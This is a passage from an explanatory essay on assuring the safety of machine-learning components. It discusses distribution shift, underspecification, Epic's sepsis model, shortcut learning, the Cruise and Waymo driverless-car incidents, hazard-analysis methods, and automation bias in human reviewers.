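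*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) identifies two assumptions that make a useful guarantee possible. One is covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the right answer for any given input stays the same. Darkness is an example, since a pedestrian at night is still a pedestrian. This assumption also requires that every kind of input met in use had some chance of appearing in the training data, so a new type of scooter breaks it. The other is label shift, in which the proportions of the answers change but each class looks the same as before, as when a ward admits more patients with a disease that shows itself in the usual way. Unlabelled inputs alone cannot show how far reality departs from either assumption, so engineers have to justify the one they use from knowledge of the road or the ward.

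### Three causes of distribution shift

The National Academies distinguish three causes, and engineers have a different chance of bounding the error for each.

The first is a gap in coverage, where the system enters a part of its operational design domain that the training data left out. A network trained on clear pictures of stop signs, for example, would have difficulty with signs in harsh weather. The National Academies also show a robot whose success at grasping objects drops drastically when the scene or the shape of its gripper changes. Developers have no error rate for a condition they never tested, so they have no basis for calculating a bound on performance.

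The second cause is training in simulation, which developers often need for rare, dangerous situations. They can compare the simulator with reality in situations they can stage safely, such as braking for a dummy on a test track. They have to assume that the simulator is equally accurate for situations that are too dangerous to stage.

The third cause is a change in how common the difficult cases are. Since training favours common cases, the error rate rises when rare ones become common. The National Academies give the example of a medical imaging system trained at a university hospital and then used where most patients are military veterans or live in rural areas.

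Suppose a pedestrian detector makes errors on 1 percent of inputs by day and 20 percent at night, and that a fraction w of its use is at night. Its overall error is

R = (1 − w) × 1% + w × 20%

If 2 percent of use is at night, the overall error is 1.38 percent. If a delivery company buys the same car and drives it at night half the time, the error is 10.5 percent, even though the component is unchanged. A developer who reported only the first figure would hide most of the risk.

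Engineers can still bound the overall error rate in this case if the rate within each condition stays the same. Whatever the mix of day and night, the overall rate can't exceed 20 percent, the rate in the worse condition. This is a strong reason to measure each condition separately, as in the scenario-driven development that the National Academies describe.

### Equal test scores, different behaviour

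Two components with the same error rate in training conditions can perform differently elsewhere. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it can produce many components that do equally well on held-back data. Developers then can't use that data to choose between the components, and which one they get depends on an arbitrary detail of the process.

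D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of the image classifier ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the arbitrary choices a computer makes during training. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, they scored 75.9 percent on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, the average fell to 19.7 percent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, so scores as far apart as 17 and 22 percent were not unusual. A copy's score on ordinary photographs had no clear correlation with its scores on corrupted images.

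The team found the same problem in a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. They trained ten versions that differed only in the random starting values of the final training stage, and tested them on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. The versions' accuracy varied more on the new camera type than on the standard test set. Two versions gave probabilities that were almost equally reliable for the four camera types in the training data but differed markedly in reliability for the new one.

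The average loss can be a larger problem than this spread. All 50 copies of ResNet-50 did badly on pixelated images, and their average loss of 56 points was far greater than the differences between them. On photographs of objects in unusual settings, the copies' scores had a standard deviation of only 0.2 points. Still, the differences between copies show a limit of the Ben-David bound, which is practically the same for all 50 because they have nearly equal training error and belong to the same type of classifier.

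This result also weakens the existing practice of judging software by how people made it. One process made all 50 copies, so an assessor who looked only at the process would have to grade them all the same. Evidence about performance in unfamiliar conditions therefore applies only to the trained network that was tested, and developers have to collect it again after retraining, even if they change only the seed.

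### How far newer models have closed the gap

Researchers measure robustness with collections of test images that differ from the training images in a known way. ImageNet-C, from 2019, contains the ImageNet test photographs with added blur, noise, simulated weather or digital damage at five levels of severity. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) describes ImageNetV2 as a set of new photographs collected independently by a similar procedure, so it tests robustness to the small differences that arise when someone repeats the collection. WILDS, from 2021, covers shifts that occur in practice, such as a move from one hospital's tissue samples to another's.

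Larger models made rapid progress on these tests. D'Amour and colleagues also tested a bigger classifier trained on far more images, and it scored 55.5 percent on heavily pixelated photographs, compared with 19.7 percent for ResNet-50. But part of this progress comes from training on images like those in the tests. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that developers now train models on huge collections of web images, which already contain blurred and badly compressed pictures. A good score on ImageNet-C may therefore show only that the model was trained on images with similar damage.

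Li and colleagues made a harder test from six artificial distortions that rarely occur on the web. For example, they cut pictures into tiles made from other pictures, or covered them with patches of unrelated images. One large model sorted undistorted pictures into 16 categories with 99.8 percent accuracy. Its accuracy on distorted pictures ranged from 88.2 percent, when the distortion was a checkerboard of light and dark squares, to 24.6 percent, when patches covered the object. After further training on the same distortions, it reached 97.8 percent on the checkerboard pictures and 67.4 percent on the patched ones. The distorted pictures therefore contained much more usable information than the model extracted when the distortions were new to it.

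People find these pictures hard too. When nineteen volunteers classified them in a laboratory, the best models matched the best person on three of the distortions and did better on the other three. A few years earlier, people had been far ahead in such comparisons. This progress weakens the claim that machine vision is always more fragile than human vision, but it doesn't give engineers a bound. A functional safety standard requires a tolerable rate of harm, and a model can match a person on badly distorted pictures and still exceed that rate.

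The remaining weaknesses are uneven. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested models that answer questions about pictures, using 133 combinations of disturbance and severity. The nine models in the main comparison answered between 85 and 91 percent of the questions in one benchmark correctly when the pictures were undisturbed. Most mild disturbances lowered their accuracy by a percentage point or less, but the worst disturbance for each model lowered it by between 26 and 34 points. These large losses came from operations such as enlarging the picture or bending it slightly like a rubber sheet.

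How bad a picture looked to a person was a poor guide to how much it lowered the models' scores. Making pictures much darker lowered scores by 1.6 points on average, while a mild blur, like the view through frosted glass, lowered them by 8.1. Engineers therefore cannot test only the disturbances that look worst to them and assume that the others will do less damage. Larger models weren't reliably safer. In one family, the 4-billion-parameter version lost at most 26.3 points and the 30-billion-parameter version lost at most 29.4. Saxena and colleagues used fairly small open models, and the strongest models of late 2026 may lose less.

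Adversarial inputs are the worst case of the same weakness. An attacker searches for a small change to an input that makes the component fail, such as a sticker on a vehicle that keeps a network from detecting it. Ordinary tests measure average performance on inputs that arise by chance, but an attacker can find an input that a fleet might never meet by chance and present it every day. The National Academies reported in 2025 that researchers had not raised accuracy under attack much above 70 percent on a well-established benchmark. Mathematicians can bound the effect of some attacks by proving that certain networks withstand every change below a fixed size, but their methods cover only narrow types of change and do not work for large networks. Pavlitska and colleagues recommend that carmakers analyse accidental failures and attacks together, since both can result from the same sensitivity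 to small changes.

### Evidence from hospitals: the Epic sepsis model

Benchmarks use disturbances that researchers choose, whereas hospitals provide evidence from real use. The best-documented case is a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. It calculates a risk score for each patient every 15 minutes.

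*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) checked the scores against the records of 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. These patients had 38,455 stays between December 2018 and October 2019, and developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays. The study measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than one without it. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5. Epic had reported between 0.76 and 0.83, but the study found 0.63. At the alert threshold studied, the model missed 67 percent of sepsis cases while flagging 18 percent of all stays. Only about one in eight flagged patients had sepsis.

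Distribution shift explains only part of that difference. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which the Michigan team considered imprecise. The two groups therefore labelled sepsis differently, which raises λ in the Ben-David bound. No amount of unlabelled patient data would have revealed this problem. The model was a form of regression, much simpler than a neural network, so even a simple component can transfer badly.

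Later studies found large differences between hospitals. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined three studies of the first sepsis model, including the one from Michigan. The average AUC was 0.65, and AUCs at the 11 sites ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. The two sites with the lowest AUCs also had the highest rates of sepsis, about 12 percent.

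Epic's other models differed in how much their performance dropped outside the company. A model that predicts whether a patient will deteriorate had an average AUC of 0.79 outside the company, almost the same as Epic's own 0.80. The AUC of a model that predicts death fell from 0.89 to 0.76. A hospital therefore can't estimate how well a model will perform at a new site by subtracting a standard amount from the developer's figure.

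Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. Hospitals can fine-tune it on data from their own past patients, and it uses a clinical definition of sepsis, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed the second version's use in 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems, all of which had fine-tuned it.

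| Health system | AUC | Score threshold that catches 60% of sepsis cases | Share of flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The second version did better than the first at every site. On the same patients, the first version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. Epic had reported 0.83 to 0.86 for the second version, which this time was close to what outsiders found. The results exclude patients who developed sepsis within the first hour and had no blood count yet. These patients made up 10 to 30 percent of sepsis cases, depending on the site.

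The thresholds still differed greatly after local training. If the Michigan hospital had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60 percent of its sepsis cases. Each hospital has to find its own threshold, and to do that it needs to know which of its patients really had sepsis.

### Can words describe where a component is weak?

Engineers often respond to these problems by restricting a component to a set of conditions, called its operational design domain. This limits the error only if the domain's boundaries roughly match the boundaries of good performance. Defining the domain with words such as rain, night or motorway can exclude obvious dangers and help engineers organise their tests, but these categories do not reliably match the changes in input that make a network fail.

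Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, use the example of a system that finds the runway in camera images during landing. They distinguish the images that satisfy the operational design domain, those that resemble the training data, and those on which the network is accurate enough. These groups overlap only partly, so the network may be accurate on an image unlike its training data and wrong on one that resembles it. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives an example from driving. The operational design domain of a car built for Europe excludes a Chinese traffic sign, but it includes a European sign that the network did not learn, so the written limits do not prevent errors on that sign.

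One difficulty is that ordinary words describe driving conditions too coarsely. Suppose the detector's 20 percent error at night is an average of 5 percent on lit streets and 65 percent on unlit ones, with a quarter of its night driving on unlit streets. If the car moves to a town where half the night driving is on unlit streets, its error at night rises to 35 percent. The operational design domain still specifies "night", but the earlier limit of 20 percent no longer holds. Engineers could add street lighting to the description, but the error might still vary with wet tarmac or dark clothing. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) acknowledges that nobody can list every conceivable driving situation, and argues that a domain this complex needs more general descriptions than the usual tree of categories.

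The words for conditions also imply an order, such as from light rain to heavy rain, that a network's performance may not follow. People expect a system that works in heavy rain to work in light rain, and engineers reason similarly when they test a few conditions and assume the ones in between are safe. The National Academies describe a general version of this assumption, that inputs between training examples should produce answers between theirs, and warn that it is difficult for some learning methods to satisfy. The frosted-glass result is a reason to test mild conditions as well as severe ones.

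Some weaknesses don't depend on the surroundings. If a software update enlarges camera images before they reach a car's network, the network could become less accurate on the same road in the same weather. The input space in ISO/PAS 8800 is better suited to this problem because it describes what the network receives. Dario and colleagues cite earlier work that translated a landing system's operating conditions into image properties, so that engineers could check whether the dataset represented them. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) describes drawing the boundary around recorded scenes instead of writing it by hand. Both methods are more precise than everyday words, but engineers still choose which properties to record, and a weakness along an unrecorded property would go undetected.

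The sepsis model shows the same limit in medicine. All four health systems used it for adults in hospital or in the emergency department, so a written statement of its intended purpose would have been the same for each. A hospital could not have used that statement to decide whether to set the threshold at 14 or 37.

### What this means for the three views

Most of this evidence does not count against the existing functional safety standards when a system's safety does not depend on the learned component's error rate, as with the factory robot and its separate stop. The standards are much weaker when the component performs the safety function. According to Pavlitska and colleagues, ISO 26262 covers neither poor performance on unfamiliar data nor sensitivity to small disturbances. ISO 21448 covers both, but developers who follow it describe the permitted operating conditions in much the same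 terms that fail to match a network's weaknesses.

Supplements are most useful for conditions that developers can name and test. A supplement could require a separate error rate for each condition, which would bound the overall error rate when the mix of conditions changes. It could also require developers to repeat the tests on every retrained version, because underspecification makes the old results unreliable. For products such as the sepsis model, it could require a test at each site before anyone acts on the alerts. The second Epic model supports this approach, but Epic also changed the type of model and the definition of sepsis, so local training may not account for all of the improvement. None of these requirements would bound the error rate in a condition that nobody has thought to test.

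The case for a different kind of standard is strongest here, because the information needed to bound the error becomes available only during use. Once a company or hospital has correct answers for data from its own roads or patients, it can measure the error directly. But by then people have already been exposed to the risk, and someone has to keep repeating the measurement because conditions change.

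Someone also has to act on the result. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, Epic reported that more than 100 healthcare organisations still used its first sepsis model, according to Wong, Currey and colleagues. Some may have tested it locally and found it worked well enough. But a safety case that depends on monitoring needs to state what error rate would make the component unacceptable and who would then have to switch it off.

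## Can hazard analysis cover missing context?

Missing context, unlike brittleness, can make a learned component fail on an input that looks normal and resembles its training data. For example, a driverless car may detect a school bus with flashing lights but not allow for children getting off. More training data of the same kind might not fix this. Engineers have to think of the missing facts in advance, mainly through hazard analysis. In the best-documented cases, they could have identified the hazard. But Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, identified a hazard, changed its software and still had further incidents, so developers also need evidence that a correction works.

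### Shortcut learning

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails in more demanding conditions. Any cue that correlates with the label can become a shortcut. For example, one system used snow in the background to tell bears from dogs.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, many researchers trained networks to detect the disease in chest X-rays. They often took X-rays of COVID-19 patients from one collection and X-rays of other patients from another, so a network could do well by recognising where an image came from. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2021) found that such networks relied partly on the markers that show the left and right sides of an X-ray. The networks were almost perfect on test images from the same collections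 but much worse on images from other hospitals.

A radiologist would see nothing odd about those other images and would know that a marker in the corner has nothing to do with the lungs. Developers can test for this shortcut by covering the marker and checking whether the model's answer changes, but only if somebody suspects the model is using it.

Irrelevant details can sway language models too. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) altered patients' messages without changing the medical facts, for example by adding typing errors or making the wording more dramatic. The four models they tested then advised patients to manage their illness themselves about 7 to 9 percent more often. A doctor would know that a badly typed message can describe a serious illness. The models included GPT-4, which is now old, so current systems may behave differently.

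### Hidden causes and the pneumonia model

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou et al., 2015) describes a 1990s US research project that used machine learning to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest at home. Neural networks ranked patients by risk most accurately, with an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for a simpler statistical model. But another system, which produced readable rules, learned from the same data the rule that asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying.

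The pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. The model learned the result of that care without learning that the care was the reason. What it estimated was an average over the kinds of care that patients had received:

P(death | asthma) = Σ P(death | asthma, care) × P(care | asthma)

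A doctor deciding whether to send an asthma patient home needs only the risk of death for asthma patients treated at home. Suppose 95 percent of asthma patients went to intensive care, where 5 percent died, and 20 percent of those treated at home died. The model would learn the combined risk, 5.75 percent. If other patients had a risk of 11 percent, the model would rank asthma patients among the safest to send home. If a hospital used this ranking to send 1,000 asthma patients home, about 200 would die, compared with about 58 under the original mix of care.

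Testing on held-back records would not expose the error, because those patients received intensive care too and 5.75 percent of them died, as predicted. The bounds on distribution shift don't help before release either, since the shift happens only when the hospital starts acting on the model's output.

The project's researchers decided not to use the neural networks on patients. They could see the asthma rule in the readable system but worried that the networks had learned similar patterns that nobody would notice. Caruana and colleagues later built a model that adds up separate scores for each factor and for some pairs of factors. It was about as accurate as the neural networks, and a doctor could find the asthma score and correct it. This is a good argument for readable models when the inputs are things like age and medical history. It is much harder to apply to camera images, because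 individual pixels mean nothing to a doctor or driver.

Monitoring after release would probably reveal the pneumonia error, but only after more asthma patients had died than the model predicted. Monitoring can also show that a harmful model is accurate. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that predicts short survival for cancer patients with fast-growing tumours. Doctors therefore don't give these patients radiotherapy, although fast-growing tumours respond to it best. The patients die sooner, and the model looks as accurate as before. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a whole class of models can do harm in this way while still ranking patients well. A safety case that tracked only the model's accuracy would miss the harm, so the hospital also has to track what happens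 to patients under each treatment.

### Cruise's accident in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car braked, ran over her and stopped. It then pulled towards the side of the road, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour.

Exponent, an engineering firm, analysed the accident for Cruise and published its findings in January 2024. The software had detected a collision but wrongly classified it as an impact on the side of the car, so it followed a routine for getting out of traffic after a minor crash. A camera had captured the woman's legs, but the software neither classified nor tracked her as a person. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known the car had hit something and would not have driven on without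 checking.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. In November Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they respond after a collision.

### Waymo and stopped school buses

On 22 September 2025 in Atlanta, a driverless Waymo car came out of a side street and met a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and down its left side, near children who were getting off. This account comes from NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the notice that opened a federal investigation after a media report. The agency thought similar incidents had probably happened already, since Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

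Waymo explained the cause in a recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The company had designed its cars not to hold up priority vehicles, including public and school buses. In August 2025 it released software with a new method of predicting other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, a car stopped for a school bus could calculate that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on to get out of the way. The software had responded to the bus, so its error was about why the bus had stopped.

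Waymo's engineers found the problem in October while studying a rise in how often cars passed school buses. They had updated all 3,067 affected cars by 17 November, eight weeks after the first known event. Waymo knew of 12 citations related to the fault and no collisions. Officials in Texas alone had counted at least 19 illegal passes since the school year began, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls, Updates Software for Over 3000 Vehicles, US Regulator Says* (2025).

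The incidents continued after the update. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings on one in Austin on 12 January 2026. A Waymo car stopped for a bus, and this time the software sent a remote assistant the right question, which was whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant, who was in Michigan, wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

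In November 2026 NHTSA began reviewing whether the 2025 update was adequate. Most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said it had finished the update, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026). NHTSA still has to determine what caused the later incidents, and the Austin case suggests that they may not all share the original cause.

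### Closed freeway lanes and police officers

Waymo's cars drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix in six events in April 2026. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo said in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that the cars may have either failed to recognise the construction zone or wrongly given priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. A failure to recognise cones could be brittleness, but the wrong priority is missing context, because a person knows that workers may be on foot behind the cones.

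Waymo suspended freeway trips and changed the software. The cars became better at recognising construction zones, gave them more priority, and slowed down when they might be in one. Freeway trips resumed on 25 June. Even so, Waymo's cars were involved in eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). On 6 November the company updated its software to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. A few days later, three cars entered lanes that workers had closed with cones (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*).

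California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard". Two events led to the order, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Three cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 on 5 November, and the next day a car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. An officer swerved in front of it to slow it down, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The department described what the car did but not what its software detected. Most drivers would understand slow patrol cars spread across a freeway as an instruction to stay behind them, even without a sign.

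Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events, but it did report a collision in another case, which led to a separate recall that month. A car followed a police officer's directions at an intersection until something briefly blocked its view of the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). A person would assume that an officer who is out of sight for a moment is still directing traffic.

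### Failure mode and effects analysis

Could engineers have listed these cases beforehand? The answer depends partly on the method they use. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team goes through each part of a product or each step of a process, asks how it could fail, and traces the causes and effects. The team rates each failure for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, usually from 1 to 10, and multiplies the ratings to get a risk priority number:

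RPN = severity × occurrence × detection

A leaking brake hose might score 9 × 2 × 2 = 36, and a seat heater that often breaks might score 3 × 4 × 3 = 36. Most people would deal with the brakes first, so engineers can't rely on the score alone. In FMEA, engineers also examine parts separately, which is a bigger weakness when the problem is missing context. An engineer who examined Waymo's rule about priority vehicles would have found it sensible, and the rule caused this problem only when combined with a new prediction method.

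Torc, a self-driving vehicle company, has adapted FMEA to machine learning. In *Introducing The ML FMEA*, Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues analyse the process that produces a network instead of the network itself. They divide the process into eleven steps, from requesting data to analysing feedback from use, and provide a template that links possible failures at each step to known remedies. They find that ISO 21448, UL 4600 and ISO/PAS 8800 lack specific techniques for the whole process, and the template is meant to supply them.

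One failure in the template is a request for data that leaves out something important. A suggested remedy for poor requests is to involve experts in the field. In the pneumonia project, a doctor could have asked at this step for a record of each patient's treatment. Another failure is data that have gone out of date, for example because the season has changed. A team that collected all its street images in July would have very few images of school buses with flashing lights.

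The template is less useful when the misleading data look normal. Schmitt and colleagues recommend automated checks for outliers, missing values and duplicates, but the markers on the chest X-rays were none of these. The template also focuses on the training process, so a team could complete it for a new prediction network without considering another team's rule for moving out of a bus's way.

### STPA

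Leveson's System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is better suited to accidents in which nothing breaks. It treats safety as a problem of control. Analysts begin with the losses they want to prevent, such as the death of a child, and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw the system as a set of controllers that give commands and receive feedback. For a robotaxi, the controllers include the driving software, the remote assistants and the managers who approve updates.

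Analysts ask how each command could be unsafe. The table applies the method's four categories to a car approaching a stopped school bus.

| How a command can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give a command that is needed | The software does not brake for the bus |
| The controller gives a command that creates a hazard | The software steers the car around the front of the bus |
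| The command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The software brakes after the car has passed the stop arm |
| The command ends too soon or lasts too long | The software releases the brakes while the stop arm is still out |

Finally, analysts look for reasons why a controller might act this way. A common reason is an error in its process model, which is its representation of the thing it controls. Waymo's software released the brakes because its process model represented the bus as waiting for the car to move. An analyst who asked why a car might leave a stopped bus too early would have had a good chance of finding the rule about priority vehicles. The same analysis would cover the remote assistant's wrong answer, because STPA treats people as controllers too.

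That judgement was made with hindsight, and nobody has shown that STPA would have caught the problem before release. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) reports that, in comparisons with older methods, STPA found the same accident scenarios and many more, often involving software. Leveson and Thomas both helped develop the method, and finding more scenarios on paper doesn't prove that a company will prevent more accidents. Researchers also have less experience of applying it to learned components, though Schmitt and colleagues mention a 2024 analysis of a chatbot.

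### Foreseeable cases and endless lists

The argument that these cases were foreseeable is strong. Texas law requires drivers to remain stopped for a school bus that is loading children, and learner drivers know to keep out of a coned-off lane. An analyst could have written down both hazards without knowing anything about neural networks, as with the pedestrian in Tempe.

In several of the cases, the car also had a plausible reason to move, and the software gave that reason too much weight. Cruise's car moved to clear the road after a crash, Waymo's cars moved to stop blocking a bus, and some may have entered closed lanes to avoid other hazards. Analysts could go through every rule that makes a car move and ask when moving would do the most harm. This would be far easier than imagining every strange event on a road.

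One objection is that the list of hazards has no end. Cummings writes in IEEE Spectrum that failures are hard to predict because developers can't model every possibility. She also doubts that these systems can understand a situation or consider factors they haven't observed. Before the October 2023 accident, Cruise's cars had driven through active firefighting scenes and over fallen power lines.

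The list grows quickly when it includes combinations. If a driving system had 200 rules and learned functions, analysts could check each one separately, but there would be 19,900 pairs and more than 1.3 million groups of three. The school-bus failure involved at least three: the requirement to stop for the bus, the rule about priority vehicles and the new prediction method. Engineers may also have to repeat the analysis after each update, since the two rules had worked together acceptably until the prediction method changed.

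STPA makes the task more manageable because analysts start from a small number of dangerous actions. A requirement that the car must not move while a school bus's stop arm is out applies whatever the reason for moving, including reasons nobody has thought of. Existing standards can accommodate such a requirement, but the car still has to recognise the stop arm and respond correctly. In another recall, Waymo reported that its cars might slow down but not stop after detecting a possibly impassable flooded lane on a fast road (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026).

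Some context has no single visible sign that engineers could put in a requirement. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, according to NHTSA (2026). It was drop-off time, a crossing guard and other children were nearby, and the child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV. The agency opened an investigation, and the circumstances alone do not show that the software was at fault. But a careful driver has to infer from such circumstances that a child may be behind the SUV before seeing one. Analysts can add school drop-off times to their list, but they would also need to consider a ball rolling into the road, an ice-cream van and countless other clues.

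Defenders of hazard analysis can answer that the list of hazards only has to cover enough of the risk to make the remainder tolerable. Waymo reports that its cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers overall. If such figures are good evidence, they suggest that a car can miss some context and still avoid most crashes.

The closed lanes are a more serious problem for this defence because they were a known hazardous scenario, in the terms of ISO 21448, by April at the latest. Waymo analysed the hazard, changed the software and returned to the freeways, but its cars entered closed lanes again in the autumn. Waymo lacked good evidence that its correction would work for the many ways crews close a lane.

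California now requires such evidence before Waymo's driverless cars can return to the state's freeways. According to Potter, the company must show that the cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway hazards. "Other roadway hazards" is open-ended, so the department will have to decide which hazards Waymo must test and how many successes are enough.

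## Does a human supervisor make the system safer?

When engineers cannot show that a learned component will handle every situation, they often assign a person to catch its mistakes. In many studies, people who work with such a component do better on average than they do alone. But when the component is wrong, which is when a supervisor is needed, they often do worse than they would alone. A safety calculation that treats the supervisor as an independent check can therefore greatly understate the remaining risk.

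### Automation bias, complacency and loss of skill

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study for the research centre CSET, defines two kinds of error that automation bias leads to. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong output, as when a radiologist accepts the software's rating of a tumour as harmless. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system gave no alert, as when a radiologist overlooks a tumour that the software did not mark. The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick did much of the early research on these errors in the 1990s, using simulated flight tasks.

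*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, attributed both automation bias and complacency to how people divide their attention, according to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026). Complacency is the poor monitoring that the NTSB described after the Tempe crash. The two problems still call for different safeguards. Uber's operator in Tempe was looking away from the road, and a camera pointed at her could have detected that. A camera would not detect a problem when a doctor studies a scan carefully and still accepts a wrong rating, because the doctor looks attentive.

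Loss of skill develops more slowly. Someone who relies on a system for months may become worse at doing the task without it, which matters when the system fails or hands back control. The opposite problem is disuse, in which people ignore a system that is right. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes that false alarms often cause disuse.

### How a supervisor enters the calculation

Suppose a model is wrong in a fraction e of cases and a reviewer catches a fraction c of its errors. The fraction of cases that are still wrong after review is

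r = e × (1 − c)

If the model is wrong in 2 percent of cases and the reviewer catches 90 percent of the errors, 0.2 percent of cases remain wrong. If seeing the model's answer cuts the catch rate to 45 percent, 1.1 percent remain wrong, more than five times as many, even though the model and the reviewer's qualifications are the same.

This formula leaves out errors that the reviewer adds. In the Austin school-bus incident, for example, Waymo's software asked the right question and the remote assistant gave the wrong answer. If the reviewer wrongly overrides a fraction o of the model's correct outputs, the total becomes

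r = e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × o

| Share of the model's errors caught | Cases still wrong if the reviewer never overrides a correct output | Cases still wrong if the reviewer overrides 1% of correct outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.20% | 1.18% |
| 45% | 1.10% | 2.08% |

In the bottom right cell, the reviewer makes the system slightly worse than the model alone. Even a careful reviewer can cancel much of the benefit by overruling correct outputs, because a model with a 2 percent error rate produces 49 correct outputs for every wrong one.

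The share of errors a supervisor catches, c, is hard to estimate for learned components. Their errors can be rare, and at a workshop reported in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), David Bates of Harvard University worried that people will watch AI less closely as it becomes more accurate. If the model's error rate fell from 2 to 1 percent and the catch rate fell from 90 to 80 percent, uncaught errors would remain at 0.2 percent of cases, so the system would be no safer.

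The errors can also be plausible. A wrong diagnosis from a language model reads much like a right one and comes with a fluent explanation, whereas a broken thermometer may show an impossible temperature. A supervisor also can't easily learn when to be suspicious, because the errors are hard to predict. In the image tests described earlier, a mild blur could lower a model's accuracy more than severe darkness.

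### Experiments with wrong advice

The 45 percent catch rate is close to one that researchers have measured. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on BI-RADS, a scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a rating presented as an AI system's, and the researchers had deliberately made 12 of the 40 ratings wrong. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) reports that very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82.3 percent of the time when the rating they were shown was right and 45.5 percent when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were correct 79.7 and 19.8 percent of the time.

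These figures compare right suggestions with wrong ones, so the drop includes the loss of useful help as well as the harm from bad advice. Because 30 percent of the suggestions were wrong, the readers also had more chances to notice a problem than they would with a good product. In a simulated study of 223 health professionals, wrong AI advice pushed accuracy significantly below the unaided baseline, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*.

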